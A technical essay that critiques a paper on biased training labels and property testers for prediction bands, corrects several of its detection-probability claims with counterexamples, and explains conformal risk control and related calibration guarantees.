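This agrees with the theorems but does not test them closely. The paper shows only two sizes and does not report d, n, p, α or M. Five units exceed d only if there are at most four features, whereas the theorems assume a large d. Because of the cap, h is not a polynomial. The simulation also uses σ(x) = max(0, x), which has no component of odd degree 3 or higher and so violates a condition of the borrowed theorem. This probably does no harm here, because this h is symmetric in x₁ and involves only even degrees.

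The unreported values determine whether the rule breaks at all. Averaged over Z, the error is p·min(M, αx₁⁴), and its steepest downward slope is 4pα^(1/4)M^(3/4). The sum g + h breaks the rule only if this slope exceeds β₁. With α = 1 and M = 10, the slope is about 1.12 if 5% of labels are affected and 0.22 if 1% are. If β₁ = 0.5, g + h breaks the rule at 5% but does not at 1%, however large the network is.

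### A structural conflict

Overman and colleagues call the regime with many hidden units "underspecified", but the theorem describes a structural conflict in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues, because no near-optimal model has the property. With squared error, a model's excess loss is its squared distance from the average recorded label, here g + h, so any model whose excess loss is below R² lacks the property.

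The theorem also doesn't require more parameters than data points, which is the usual reason for calling a network underspecified. It allows n to be far larger than N, as long as both are well above dˢ.

In a structural conflict, the wrong model gets the better test score. If the held-out labels contain the same error as the training labels, a model with the property has an excess loss of at least R², and a larger test set only makes it look more clearly worse. *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which models appeared to perform well even with 25% of the labels wrong, when the training and validation data contained the same labelling errors.

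The prostate cancer models do not fit this description well. Enforcing the doctors' rule did not lower the test score, although the measure may be too coarse to show a small loss. Vallon and colleagues also show that a neural network and an XGBoost model trained on the same data both break the rule on cancer stage, but their curves are very different. If both had converged to the same biased target, their curves would look alike.

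### Real networks and the word "always"

In the published abstract, Overman and colleagues write that pre-trained models "will always require alignment techniques" if the training data contain "even small biases". Another version is worded more carefully, stating that more data or parameters in a random feature model do not remove the need for such techniques when the labels are biased.

The large-network theorem supports the claim that a model will lack the property if the label error is strong enough for g + h to lack it and the model fits the labels well enough. The theorems do not show that biased labels always have this effect. A bias that adds the same amount to every label leaves every rise and fall unchanged, and the 1% error above is too weak to break the rule. The theorem on intermediate networks also describes biased data that produce a model with the property.

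This conditional claim extends well beyond random features, because any training method that approaches the lowest possible squared error must approach g + h, whatever the network's design. The size thresholds are less likely to carry over. Misiakiewicz and Montanari warn of important gaps between real networks and simplified ones, and a major gap is that random feature models freeze the first layer. To learn an error such as x₁⁴, which depends on a single input feature, a network that trains its first layer can direct a few units at that feature, whereas a random feature model needs more than d⁴ units. Real networks may therefore learn such an error at much smaller sizes.

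Later work on systematic label errors suggests the same, but offers little direct evidence about model size. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a code benchmark, cites earlier research in which higher-capacity models reproduced the systematic label errors in their training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that neural networks often tolerate many random label errors, but that the reward models used to train chatbots are likely to learn a bias that raters share from working under similar conditions.

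The standard model of such comparisons assumes that the log-odds of people preferring one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. If a shared bias raises the recorded preference from 60% to 70%, the fitted difference rises from 0.41 to 0.85. Collecting more comparisons with the same bias would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise.

Developers could instead try to measure the error and remove it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as an imperfect measurement of a true value and separates errors caused by ambiguous items, the habits of particular annotators and one person's inconsistency. Disagreement among annotators can expose some of these errors, but not an error they all share. The labels alone determine only the sum g + h, not g and h separately. To tell which part is the error, a developer needs outside knowledge, such as the doctors'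 rule that predicted survival must not rise with cancer stage.

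## How a required property is defined and tested

To apply outside knowledge such as the doctors' rule, a user must state it precisely enough for a computer to check. Overman and colleagues define a required property as a set of functions, P, and a model satisfies the property if it belongs to P. The definition comes from property testing, a branch of computer science that studies how to use a few values of a large object, such as a function, to tell whether the object has a property or is far from having it.

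### Bands, accommodation and distance

A user who cannot change a model f can still put an interval around each prediction. A prediction band F gives each input x a set of possible outputs F(x), here the interval from f(x) − λ to f(x) + λ, though Overman and colleagues also allow different widths above and below the prediction. The band accommodates a property P if some function g in P lies inside the band at every input.

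Suppose a model predicts survival chances of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.70 for one patient at four successive stages. With a half-width of 0.02, the interval runs from 0.78 to 0.82 at the second stage and from 0.83 to 0.87 at the third. Every function inside the band therefore rises between these two stages, which breaks the doctors' rule. With a half-width of 0.03, the two intervals overlap, and a function with the values 0.90, 0.825, 0.825 and 0.70 fits. In general, the half-width must be at least half of the largest rise from any stage to a later one. Here the largest rise is 0.05, so the half-width must be at least 0.025.

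Accommodating a property is weaker than satisfying it. The model's predictions still break the rule, but the band contains a function that obeys it. A band from 0 to 1 at every input would accommodate any rule that survival chances can obey, but it would be useless to a doctor.

The distance of a band from a property is the smallest share of inputs at which a function with the property must leave the band:

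d(F, P) = min over g in P of Pr[g(X) is outside F(X)]

In the example with half-width 0.02, the function with values 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.70 leaves the band only at the third stage. If the four stages are equally common, the distance is 0.25. If half of the patients are at the second stage and 5% at the third, the distance is 0.05, because the best choice of g has the function leave the band at the third stage rather than the more common second stage.

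This distance counts the inputs at which g leaves the band but ignores how far outside it goes. *Lp-Testing*, by Berman, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev, studies distances that measure how much the values must change, which are better suited to noisy numerical data. Widening the band by λ also takes size into account, because it allows every violation that could be corrected by shifting each prediction by at most λ.

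### Which inputs the distance counts

The distance also depends on the distribution of X. Overman and colleagues assume this is the empirical distribution of the calibration set, which gives each record in the set equal probability and every other input zero probability. For rules about a single feature, this choice can make the distance meaningless.

Suppose that no two patients in the calibration set match on all features other than stage, which is likely when there are 22 others. Let g give each patient, at every stage, the model's prediction at that patient's recorded stage. Then g is constant in stage, so it never rises with stage. It also equals the model's prediction on every record in the set, so it stays within the band there, however narrow the band is. Every band is therefore at distance zero from the doctors' rule, and a theorem about bands at a distance greater than zero would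 be true but would never apply.

The distance becomes informative if X combines one record's other features with a value of the tested feature drawn independently from the whole dataset. With 1,000 patients and ten stages, X then covers 10,000 combinations, and g must satisfy the rule across all ten stages for each patient. The distance can also be positive without independent draws if many records share their other features, as they might in a dataset with only a few categories.

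However, independent draws can create unrealistic inputs. If a model uses a patient's age and years since diagnosis, these draws can produce a 45-year-old who was diagnosed 50 years ago. D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate models can differ widely on inputs unlike their training data. A violation at an impossible input may therefore widen the band for real patients. A user could exclude impossible combinations, but would then need a test designed for the remaining ones.

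### Testers that check a few inputs

Computing the distance exactly can require the model's prediction for every combination. A tester instead draws a few inputs at random and looks for evidence of a violation. Goldreich and Ron (2011), in *On Proximity Oblivious Testing*, define a proximity-oblivious tester for ordinary functions, and Overman and colleagues extend the definition to bands. The tester must meet two conditions:

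1. If the band accommodates the property, the tester always accepts.
2. If the band's distance from the property is greater than ε, the tester rejects with probability at least ρ(ε), where ρ(ε) is above zero and never falls as ε grows.

The function ρ is the detection probability. The tester is "oblivious" of proximity because it follows the same steps whatever distance the user cares about.

Suppose a model recommends drug doses, and no dose may exceed a ceiling c(x) that depends on the patient. The tester draws one patient and rejects if the band's entire interval for that patient lies above the ceiling. It never rejects a band that contains a permitted dose for every patient. It rejects with probability equal to the share of patients for whom the band contains no permitted dose, so ρ(ε) = ε.

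Repeating the tester and accepting only if every run accepts gives a more reliable answer. With ρ(ε) = 0.05, 22 independent runs detect a band at distance greater than ε with probability 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. Goldreich and Ron show that, in general, about 1/ρ(ε) runs are enough for a probability of two thirds. The guarantee in the main theorem of Overman and colleagues also becomes weaker as ρ gets smaller.

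### Constant in one feature

A user may require that predictions not change with one feature, such as a loan applicant's gender, if the others stay the same. The tester for this property works as follows:

1. Draw a record and keep all its features except the tested one.
2. Draw two values of the tested feature independently from the dataset, and combine each with the kept features.
3. Reject if the band's intervals for the two resulting inputs do not overlap.

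If a function g that ignores the feature lies inside the band, it has the same value for both inputs, and that value belongs to both intervals. The intervals therefore overlap, and the tester accepts.

Overman and colleagues describe step 2 in two other ways. In their main text, the tester draws two complete records. This works for a model with only one feature, but with more features it can reject a model that ignores the tested one, because the two records may get different predictions when their other features differ. In their appendix, the tester keeps the other features fixed, as above, but uses the record's own value of the tested feature as one of the two values.

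That version can miss violations. Suppose the feature has three equally common values and, for every record, the model predicts 0.50 at the record's own value and 0.35 and 0.65 at the other two. With a half-width of 0.1, the interval around 0.50 overlaps both of the others, so the tester never rejects. But the intervals around 0.35 and 0.65 do not overlap, so any constant falls outside at least one of the three intervals. Drawing both values independently detects this violation with probability 2/9.

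Overman and colleagues state that the detection probability is ε². In their proof, they pick an arbitrary function g with the property. Because g lies outside the band on more than a fraction ε of inputs, it misses both drawn intervals with probability above ε². They then conclude that the two intervals cannot overlap, which does not follow. If every interval is [0, 1] and g = 5, g misses them all, but they all overlap.

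The detection probability of ε² is still correct if the tester draws both values independently. To prove this, we hold the other features fixed and consider the n equally likely intervals the draws can produce, counting repeated values separately. We suppose that every constant misses at least m of these intervals.

1. Number the intervals in order of their right endpoints, b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ.
2. Choose an interval i and use its right endpoint bᵢ as the constant. At least m intervals miss it, and each lies entirely to its left or entirely to its right.
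3. An interval entirely to the left has a smaller right endpoint, so it comes before i in the order. There are at most i − 1 of these, which leaves at least m − (i − 1) intervals entirely to the right.
4. Interval i ends at bᵢ, so it does not overlap any interval entirely to the right of bᵢ.
5. Adding up these pairs for i = 1, 2, …, m gives at least m + (m − 1) + … + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 pairs that do not overlap. No pair is counted twice, because i is always the interval on the left.

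Each pair accounts for two of the n² possible draws, one in each order, so the tester rejects with probability at least m(m + 1)/n². This is more than (m/n)², the square of the distance for these fixed features.

A function that ignores the tested feature can take a different constant value for each combination of the other features, so the overall distance is the average of the distances for each combination. The average of the squared distances is at least the square of the average distance, so the tester rejects with probability above ε² whenever the overall distance is above ε.

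For example, take ten equally likely intervals, of which seven are [0, 10] and the others are [1, 2], [4, 5] and [7, 8]. The best constant misses two intervals, so the distance is 0.2. Three pairs do not overlap, so the tester rejects with probability 6/100. This equals m(m + 1)/n² with m = 2 and n = 10, so the bound in the proof cannot be improved in general.

Published results on intersecting sets support the same conclusion. In *Helly-Type Theorems in Property Testing*, Chakraborty, Pratap and colleagues (2013) consider whether a set of points fits inside a movable shape of fixed size. On a line, the shape is an interval of fixed length. If every placement of the interval leaves out at least a share ε of the points, then at least a share ε² of all pairs are too far apart to fit in it together. For a band of constant width, the points are the model's predictions. The result follows from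 the sharp form of the fractional Helly theorem, which Gil Kalai proved in 1984 and which *Helly-type Problems* (2021) describes as centrally important in this area. The theorem also covers intervals of different lengths.

### Decreasing in one feature

The tester for the doctors' rule draws its inputs in the same way but compares them differently. Let x₁ be the input with the smaller value of the tested feature and x₂ the one with the larger value. The tester rejects if

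max F(x₁) < min F(x₂)

This means that the entire interval at the smaller value lies below the interval at the larger one, so every function inside the band rises between them. If a decreasing function g fits inside the band, then max F(x₁) ≥ g(x₁) ≥ g(x₂) ≥ min F(x₂), and the tester accepts. (Here "decreasing" allows the function to stay level.)

Overman and colleagues again claim a detection probability of ε², but for this property the claim is false. Suppose that a feature has 100 equally common values and that, as it increases, the model predicts

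99, 100, 97, 98, 95, 96, …, 3, 4, 1, 2

The predictions fall overall, but they rise by 1 within each of the 50 pairs of neighbours. Making the list decreasing requires changing at least one number in each pair, and one is enough, so the distance is 0.5. The tester rejects only if it draws both members of the same pair. Of the 100 × 100 equally likely draws, 100 do this, so the detection probability is 1/100. To match ε², it would have to be at least about 1/4. These figures are the same for any band with a half-width below 0.5.

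The proof has the same error as before. Any decreasing function misses at least 50 of the 100 predictions, so it misses both of two random draws at least a quarter of the time. But the two draws usually come from different pairs, and then some other decreasing function fits both. The proof works for constants because a single value must fit all the intervals, while a decreasing function can follow the overall fall in the list.

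The university lecture *Sublinear Algorithms* (Raskhodnikova, 2025) uses the mirror image of this list, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3 and so on, to show that comparing random pairs is a poor test of whether a list is sorted. The violations in both lists are small. In the list of 100, shifting each prediction up or down by 0.5 removes them all, so a band with a half-width of 0.5 accommodates the property.

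A correct lower bound follows from a diagram called the violation graph, which Seshadhri and Gray (2017), in *Sublinear algorithms for graphs*, use to analyse such tests. It draws a line between every two inputs that together break the rule. If we remove enough inputs to eliminate every line, a decreasing function fits the rest, and we can fill in values for the removed inputs. The smallest number of inputs that we must remove is therefore the distance times n. There must be at least as many lines as this, because removing one end of every line would be enough. When the distance is above ε, more than εn pairs break the rule, and the tester rejects with probability above

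2εn/n² = 2ε/n

The list of 100 has exactly this probability, 2 × 0.5/100. The same argument works for bands. So on a fixed dataset, the tester has a positive detection probability and meets Overman and colleagues' definition. It does not meet Goldreich and Ron's main definition, which covers functions of every size and requires ρ to depend only on the distance.

The result is better for a feature with few distinct values, such as tumour stage. Let k be the number of values, which need not be equally common. In each pair of values that breaks the rule, mark the rarer one. The marked values together have a probability of at least the distance d, since removing them would eliminate every violation. A marked value with probability p has a partner that is at least as common, so the tester draws that pair with probability at least 2p². At most k − 1 values are marked, because the most common one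 never is, so these terms add up to at least 2d²/(k − 1). Averaging over the other features gives ρ(ε) = 2ε²/(k − 1). The claimed ε² holds for features with two or three values, but for the ten tumour stages the bound is only about 0.22ε².

A better choice of pairs helps when there are many values. Raskhodnikova describes a test that compares only certain pairs of positions in a list of length n. There are at most n log₂ n of these pairs, and they link any two positions either directly or through one position in between. Call a number bad if it belongs to a chosen pair that breaks the rule. The other numbers must be in order, because each step between two of them respects the rule. If the distance is at least ε, there are at least εn bad numbers and so at least εn/2 chosen pairs that break the rule. A random chosen pair then exposes a violation with probability at least

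ε/(2 log₂ n)

With a million values and ε = 0.5, this is about 1 in 80. For a list with the same pattern as the one above, comparing two random positions would succeed only once in a million draws.

*Adaptive Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity on the Line* (Belovs, 2018) proves that the logarithm is unavoidable. Any tester for this property needs a number of values proportional to log(εn)/ε when ε is small, even if it chooses each input based on earlier answers and sometimes rejects a function that has the property. If comparing two random inputs had a detection probability of ε² for every n, about 1/ε² repetitions would make a reliable tester for a list of any length, which would contradict the theorem when n is large.

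Raskhodnikova's argument does not apply directly to bands. Suppose the predictions at three successive stages are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.86, with a half-width of 0.05. A decreasing function fits the first two intervals, and another fits the last two, because each rise of 0.08 is less than the full width of 0.10. No decreasing function fits all three, because the total rise of 0.16 exceeds that width. Every adjacent pair of intervals can therefore pass while the whole sequence fails, which cannot happen with a single list of numbers.

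### Concave in one feature

A function is concave in a feature if its slope never increases as the feature grows. Economists often expect this of the benefit a person gets from more of the same good, since each extra unit adds less than the one before. For three values left < mid < right of the feature, let w = (right − mid)/(right − left). Concavity requires

g(mid) ≥ w·g(left) + (1 − w)·g(right)

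Overman and colleagues print the inequality for concavity in reverse, which makes it the definition of convexity used in *Testing convexity of functions over finite domains* (Belovs, Blais and Bommireddi, 2019). Their tester therefore rejects if min F(mid) is greater than w·max F(left) + (1 − w)·max F(right). Suppose a model predicts 0, 3 and 4 at temperatures of 0, 10 and 20 degrees. These predictions are concave because 3 is greater than the average of 0 and 4. The tester as printed rejects them if the band is narrow, but it accepts the predictions 0, 1 and 4, which are not concave.

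The corrected tester works as follows:

1. Draw a record and keep all its features except the tested one.
2. Draw three values of the tested feature independently from the dataset and sort them. Accept if any two are equal.
3. Compute w and reject if max F(mid) < w·min F(left) + (1 − w)·min F(right).

If a concave function g fits inside the band, the tester never rejects. The upper end of the band at the middle point, max F(mid), is at least g(mid). Because g is concave, g(mid) is at least the weighted average of g(left) and g(right), which is at least the weighted average of the band's lower ends at those two points.

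Overman and colleagues claim a detection probability of ε³, arguing that g misses each of the three intervals with probability above ε and that these misses are independent. The misses are not independent, because their tester makes the left and right inputs by shifting the middle one. The shifts can also take the feature outside the range of the data. In the proof, they also repeat the earlier error of reasoning from the misses of one particular function.

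The claim is still false after correcting the inequality and drawing the values independently. Take 99 equally common values x = 0, 1, …, 98 and predictions −x², but lower the middle prediction in each successive group of three by 1.5. The first three predictions are then 0, −2.5 and −4, which break the rule because −2.5 is below −2, the average of the other two. All 33 groups break the rule in this way. Every other set of three values obeys it, because either its middle prediction was not lowered or −x² was at least 2 above the line joining the outer two points, which is more than the 1.5 drop. At least one prediction in each group must change, so the distance ε is 1/3. But three independent draws land on the three members of one group with probability 33 × 6/99³, or about 1 in 4,900, while ε³ is 1 in 27.

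For n equally common values, the same counting as for decreasing functions gives a detection probability of 6ε/n², which this example attains. Belovs and colleagues again do better by testing convexity on a line with sets of three points at many different spacings, which takes a number of values proportional to log(εn)/ε. They also prove that no tester can improve on this by more than a constant factor when ε is at most 1/9. Both results apply to concavity, since negating a convex function makes it concave. As with decreasing functions, a tester that checks a fixed number of inputs therefore cannot guarantee a detection probability that depends only on ε.

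### Fairness and safety requirements

A requirement suits this approach if a few predictions can prove that a function breaks it. A ceiling on doses qualifies, because a single prediction above the ceiling is proof. Overman and colleagues also mention the requirement that a model never predict more than the actual outcome. One record is enough to test this, but it must include the outcome as well as the features.

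Some fairness requirements compare two predictions. One example is that a loan model must ignore gender, although this does not stop the model from using other features that reveal gender, such as occupation. Another is that a prediction must only rise or only fall as a feature increases. Overman and colleagues cite earlier work that highlights such rules in models for criminal sentencing, wages and medical triage.

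A user may also want similar people to receive similar predictions. For one numerical feature, this can mean a Lipschitz condition, where two predictions may differ by at most c times the difference in the feature. The tester rejects if the gap between two intervals is larger than this limit. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) treats Lipschitz conditions and rules about rising or falling as cases of one class, which requires a function's rate of change to stay between two bounds. Bounds of −c and c give the Lipschitz condition, and bounds of 0 and infinity give a function that never falls.

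Several requirements may need a joint test. Doctors in Vallon and colleagues' study named nine features for which predicted survival should never rise as the feature increases. Suppose a patient's predicted survival is 0.70, and it rises to 0.78 if either of two such features goes up by one step and to 0.86 if both do. A band with a half-width of 0.05 contains a function that never rises with the first feature and another that never rises with the second. It contains no function that meets both requirements, because the total rise of 0.16 exceeds the band's full width of 0.10. The band would pass a test that changes one feature at a time, so the test would have to raise both features at once to expose the violation.

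Requirements about averages do not fit this definition. Suppose a lender wants men and women to receive the same average credit score. However unequal the scores of ten applicants look, the scores of thousands of others may still balance the averages, so a tester that never rejects an acceptable model cannot reject one based on those ten. The same problem arises with equal error rates across groups and with a safety requirement that a system fail less than once in 1,000 uses, since one observed failure is compatible with a low failure rate.

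Goldreich and Ron connect the existence of proximity-oblivious testers that check a fixed number of values to the existence of short proofs that an object lacks the property. Their example of a property without such proofs is bipartiteness, which means that a graph's points can be split into two groups with no connections inside either group. An ordinary tester can check this efficiently by examining more of the graph when the user wants to detect smaller distances from the property. No proximity-oblivious tester can do it with a fixed number of checks, because the only proof that a graph is not bipartite may be a loop with more points than the tester examines.

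## How conformal risk control works and what it guarantees

A user can run the same tester on bands of different half-widths λ. If a rejection counts as a loss of 1 and an acceptance as 0, the loss depends on λ. Overman and colleagues use conformal risk control to choose λ.

Angelopoulos and colleagues first posted conformal risk control in 2022 and published it in 2024. They designed it for any loss that never rises as a setting λ becomes more cautious. In one of their examples, a model gives each pixel of an image from inside the gut a probability of belonging to a polyp, a growth that can become cancerous. The user marks every pixel whose probability is at least 1 − λ, and the loss is the share of the polyp left unmarked. Raising λ can only add marked pixels, so the loss never rises.

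### The rule

Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration point i at setting λ, and let B be an upper limit on the loss for any point. The user chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

If no λ meets this condition, the user chooses the most cautious setting, λ_max. The goal is to limit the loss on the next point. That loss is still unknown, so the sum includes its worst possible value, B.

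With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the total calibration loss plus 1 may be at most 10, so the total may be at most 9. Suppose that 99 polyp images give these totals:

| λ | Total loss | Average loss | (Total + 1)/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.2 | 0.143 | 0.152 |
| 0.6 | 10.7 | 0.108 | 0.117 |
| 0.7 | 9.5 | 0.096 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 0.087 | 0.096 |

A user who looked only at the average loss would choose 0.7. Conformal risk control chooses 0.8.

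If the loss is 1 when an interval misses the true outcome and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as split conformal prediction. For the 19 hospital patients and α = 0.1, it allows 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1 miss, so the half-width is again the 18th smallest error.

### The proof

Conformal risk control guarantees that the expected loss on the next point is at most α. This requires that the n + 1 loss functions are exchangeable, that no loss exceeds B, and that no loss rises as λ grows. Each loss must also take the lower value at any jump and be at most α at λ_max.

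Write λ̂ for the setting that the rule chooses. The proof of Angelopoulos and colleagues compares it with an ideal setting that the user cannot compute:

1. Imagine that the user also knew the new point's loss function, Lₙ₊₁. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The technical conditions ensure that λ′ exists and that the average is at most α at λ′ itself.
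2. Boundedness enters here. Since Lₙ₊₁(λ) ≤ B, any λ that meets the condition of the real rule also keeps the average of all n + 1 losses at or below α. Therefore λ′ ≤ λ̂. This also holds if no λ meets the condition, because then λ̂ = λ_max.
3. Monotonicity enters here. Since λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′, we have Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ′).
4. Exchangeability enters here. The value of λ′ depends on the n + 1 loss functions but not on their order. If we know which functions occurred but not in what order, the new point is equally likely to have any of them. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average of all n + 1 losses at λ′, which is at most α by step 1.
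5. Steps 3 and 4 together give E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ′)] ≤ α.

The proof needs λ′ because step 4 does not work for λ̂. The real rule computes λ̂ from the first n losses and leaves out the new point's loss, so swapping the new point with a calibration point can change λ̂.

A user with several losses, each with its own limit, can compute a setting for each loss and use the largest setting. Every limit still holds because raising the setting never increases a loss.

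### How close to the limit, and how small a limit

A rule that always chose λ_max would also satisfy the guarantee, so it matters how much caution the method adds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a lower bound:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1)

With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the expected loss is between 0.08 and 0.10. The lower bound requires independent data, nonnegative losses, and zero probability that a loss jumps at any λ fixed in advance.

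The gap of 2B/(n + 1) has two parts. One comes from counting the unknown loss as B when it may be as low as 0. The other arises because the total loss can drop by as much as B at a single value of λ, from just above the allowed total to well below it. Under these conditions, two losses almost never jump at the same λ, so the drop cannot be larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that come arbitrarily close to the bound, so no smaller gap holds in general. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, the gap is at most 1/(n + 1). The gap can be larger if a user tries only a coarse list of λ values, because many losses may drop between one value and the next.

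The term B also limits how small α can usefully be, because the left side of the rule is B/(n + 1) even when every calibration loss is zero. With 99 calibration points and B = 1, there is no useful setting when α is below 0.01, and at α = 0.01 the total calibration loss must be zero. With the same B, α = 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration points.

### What the expectation averages over

The expected loss averages over calibration sets as well as new points, as coverage does in split conformal prediction. But a hospital that calibrates only once cares about the deployed risk, which is the expected loss on future patients at the λ̂ it chose.

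When the loss is either 0 or 1, we can calculate how much the deployed risk varies. Suppose each point has a score, and its loss is 1 when the score is above λ. For a tester, the score is the smallest half-width at which the tester accepts. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, at most nine scores may lie above λ̂, so λ̂ is the 90th smallest score. The deployed risk is the share of future scores above λ̂.

If the scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, this share has the same distribution as the tenth smallest of 99 numbers drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. That distribution is Beta(10, 90), as the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows for split conformal prediction, and it has mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.03. The deployed risk is above 0.10 for about 46% of calibration sets and above 0.15 for about 6%.

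More calibration data reduces how far the risk exceeds 0.10 but hardly changes how often it does. With 9,999 calibration points, the standard deviation of the risk falls to 0.003, but nearly half of all calibration sets still give a risk above 0.10.

Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show a similar spread for losses that can take values between 0 and 1. For each task, they randomly split the data into calibration and test points 1,000 times and measured the average test loss each time.

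| Task and loss | Calibration points | Limit α | Mean test loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps: share of pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Photographs: share of objects missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Image labels: distance from the true class in a hierarchy | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Question answering: lack of word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

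Every mean test loss is just below its limit, as the theory predicts, but the loss in a single split can easily exceed the limit. Part of the spread across splits is noise from the test sets, which had only 781 images each for polyps.

An organisation that calibrates separately for hundreds of hospitals can rely on the average risk, because low risks in some hospitals offset high risks in others, but a single hospital with a high risk doesn't benefit from low risks elsewhere.

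### High-probability guarantees

A user in that position may prefer a high-probability guarantee, which limits the deployed risk for all but a small share δ of calibration sets:

P(deployed risk ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gave a method for losses that never increase as λ increases. For each λ, the user computes an upper confidence bound, which is at least the true risk at that λ with probability 1 − δ. The user then chooses the smallest λ for which the bound is below α at that λ and at every larger λ.

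This method checks many values of λ, but the confidence bound has to hold at only one of them. Let λ\* be the smallest λ whose true risk is at most α, and assume the risk changes continuously with λ, so that it equals α at λ\*. If the chosen λ has a risk above α, it must be smaller than λ\*, because the risk never rises with λ. The confidence bound at λ\* must then have been below the true risk there, α, which happens with probability at most δ.

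The simplest confidence bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, it requires the average calibration loss to be below

α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For δ = 0.1 and n = 99, the square root is 0.108, which exceeds α = 0.1, so no setting qualifies. With 1,000 points it is 0.034, so the average loss must be below 0.066. Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration and recommend tighter ones, including one that adapts to how much the losses vary.

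For yes-or-no losses, they recommend an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. If the true risk is 0.1, the probability of five or fewer losses among 99 points is about 6%, and the probability of six or fewer is about 12%. With δ = 0.1, the user may therefore accept at most five losses, compared with nine under conformal risk control. For continuous scores, this lowers the average deployed risk to 0.06, and the risk exceeds 0.10 for about 6% of calibration sets instead of 46%. It also makes the band wider or the prediction set larger for every patient.

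Neither guarantee implies the other in general. If the risk is at most 0.1 for 90% of calibration sets and at most 1 for the rest, the expected loss could reach 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The high-probability methods also assume independent data, while conformal risk control assumes only exchangeability.

The other main method does not need the loss to be monotone. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of λ as a series of hypothesis tests:

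1. List the settings to consider before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, take as the hypothesis to be tested that its risk is above α. Compute a p-value, which is small when the calibration losses are too low to fit this hypothesis.
3. Reject hypotheses with a procedure that makes even one false rejection with probability at most δ. Each rejection certifies a setting as safe.
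4. Use any certified setting. If there are none, the method gives no answer.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified settings are safe, so the user can choose among them after looking at the data, for example the one with the smallest prediction sets.

The number of losses allowed depends on the procedure in step 3. With ten settings and δ = 0.1, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be at most 0.01. For a yes-or-no loss with 99 points and α = 0.1, this allows only three losses. The user can instead test the settings in an order fixed in advance, such as from most to least cautious, and stop at the first one that fails. Each p-value then needs to be at most 0.1, which allows five losses. No correction is necessary because an unsafe setting can pass only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes, and the probability of this is at most δ.

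Learn then Test also works when λ consists of several numbers or when the user must limit several risks at once.

### Why non-monotone losses break the guarantee

Some useful losses can rise as λ grows. Suppose an image classifier answers only when its confidence is above λ, and the user wants at most a share α of its answers to be wrong. We can write this as a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a correct answer and α for no answer. If the average loss is at most α, so is the share of wrong answers among those given. Raising λ lowers the loss on an image from 1 to α if it makes the classifier withhold a wrong answer, but raises the loss from 0 to α if it makes the classifier withhold a correct one.

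A tester's loss can also be non-monotone if the tester draws new inputs at each width, because it may accept a narrow band by luck and then reject a wider one. Checking the same inputs at every width prevents this.

For such losses, step 3 of the proof fails because a larger λ no longer ensures a smaller loss on the new point. The expected loss can then be far above α. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an example in which the loss at every setting except the last is an independent random draw. Suppose there are 100 such settings, where each point's loss is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, followed by a last setting where the loss is always 0. With n = 9 and α = 0.2, the total calibration loss may be at most 1.

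Each setting has a 10/512 chance, or about 2%, of passing this check by luck. With 100 settings, the chance that at least one passes is 86%. The rule then chooses a setting whose true risk is 0.5, so the expected loss is 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.43, more than twice the limit. With more settings and a higher probability of loss at each, the expected loss can get arbitrarily close to B.

One remedy is to replace each point's loss at λ with the largest loss it has at λ or any larger setting. The new loss never rises as λ increases, so the guarantee applies to it, and also to the original loss, which is never larger than the new one. This works well if the original loss is nearly monotone. In the example above, however, almost every point has a loss of 1 at one of the later settings. The new loss is therefore almost always 1 until the last few settings, and the rule usually chooses the safe setting at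 the end.

### Stability in place of monotonicity

Angelopoulos (2026) gives a more general fix in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, from February 2026. The paper shows that monotonicity matters only because it makes the choice of λ stable, so that leaving out one data point when choosing λ barely increases the loss on that point.

Stability compares two ways of choosing λ using n + 1 points. In the first, the user leaves out one point, uses one rule to choose λ from the other n, and records the loss on the point left out. The user repeats this for every point and averages the losses. In the second, the user applies a reference rule to all n + 1 points and averages their losses at the resulting λ. The first rule is β-stable if its expected average loss is at most β above that of the reference rule.

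The theorem is that if the reference rule has an expected loss of at most α − β, the first rule has an expected loss of at most α on a new point. The proof uses only exchangeability. The new point is as likely as any other to be the one left out, so the expected value of each of the two averages equals the expected loss on the new point under the corresponding rule.

For monotone losses, β is zero because leaving out a point and counting its loss as B gives a λ at least as cautious as the ideal λ′ for all n + 1 points, as in steps 2 and 3 of the original proof. For other losses, one has to bound or estimate β.

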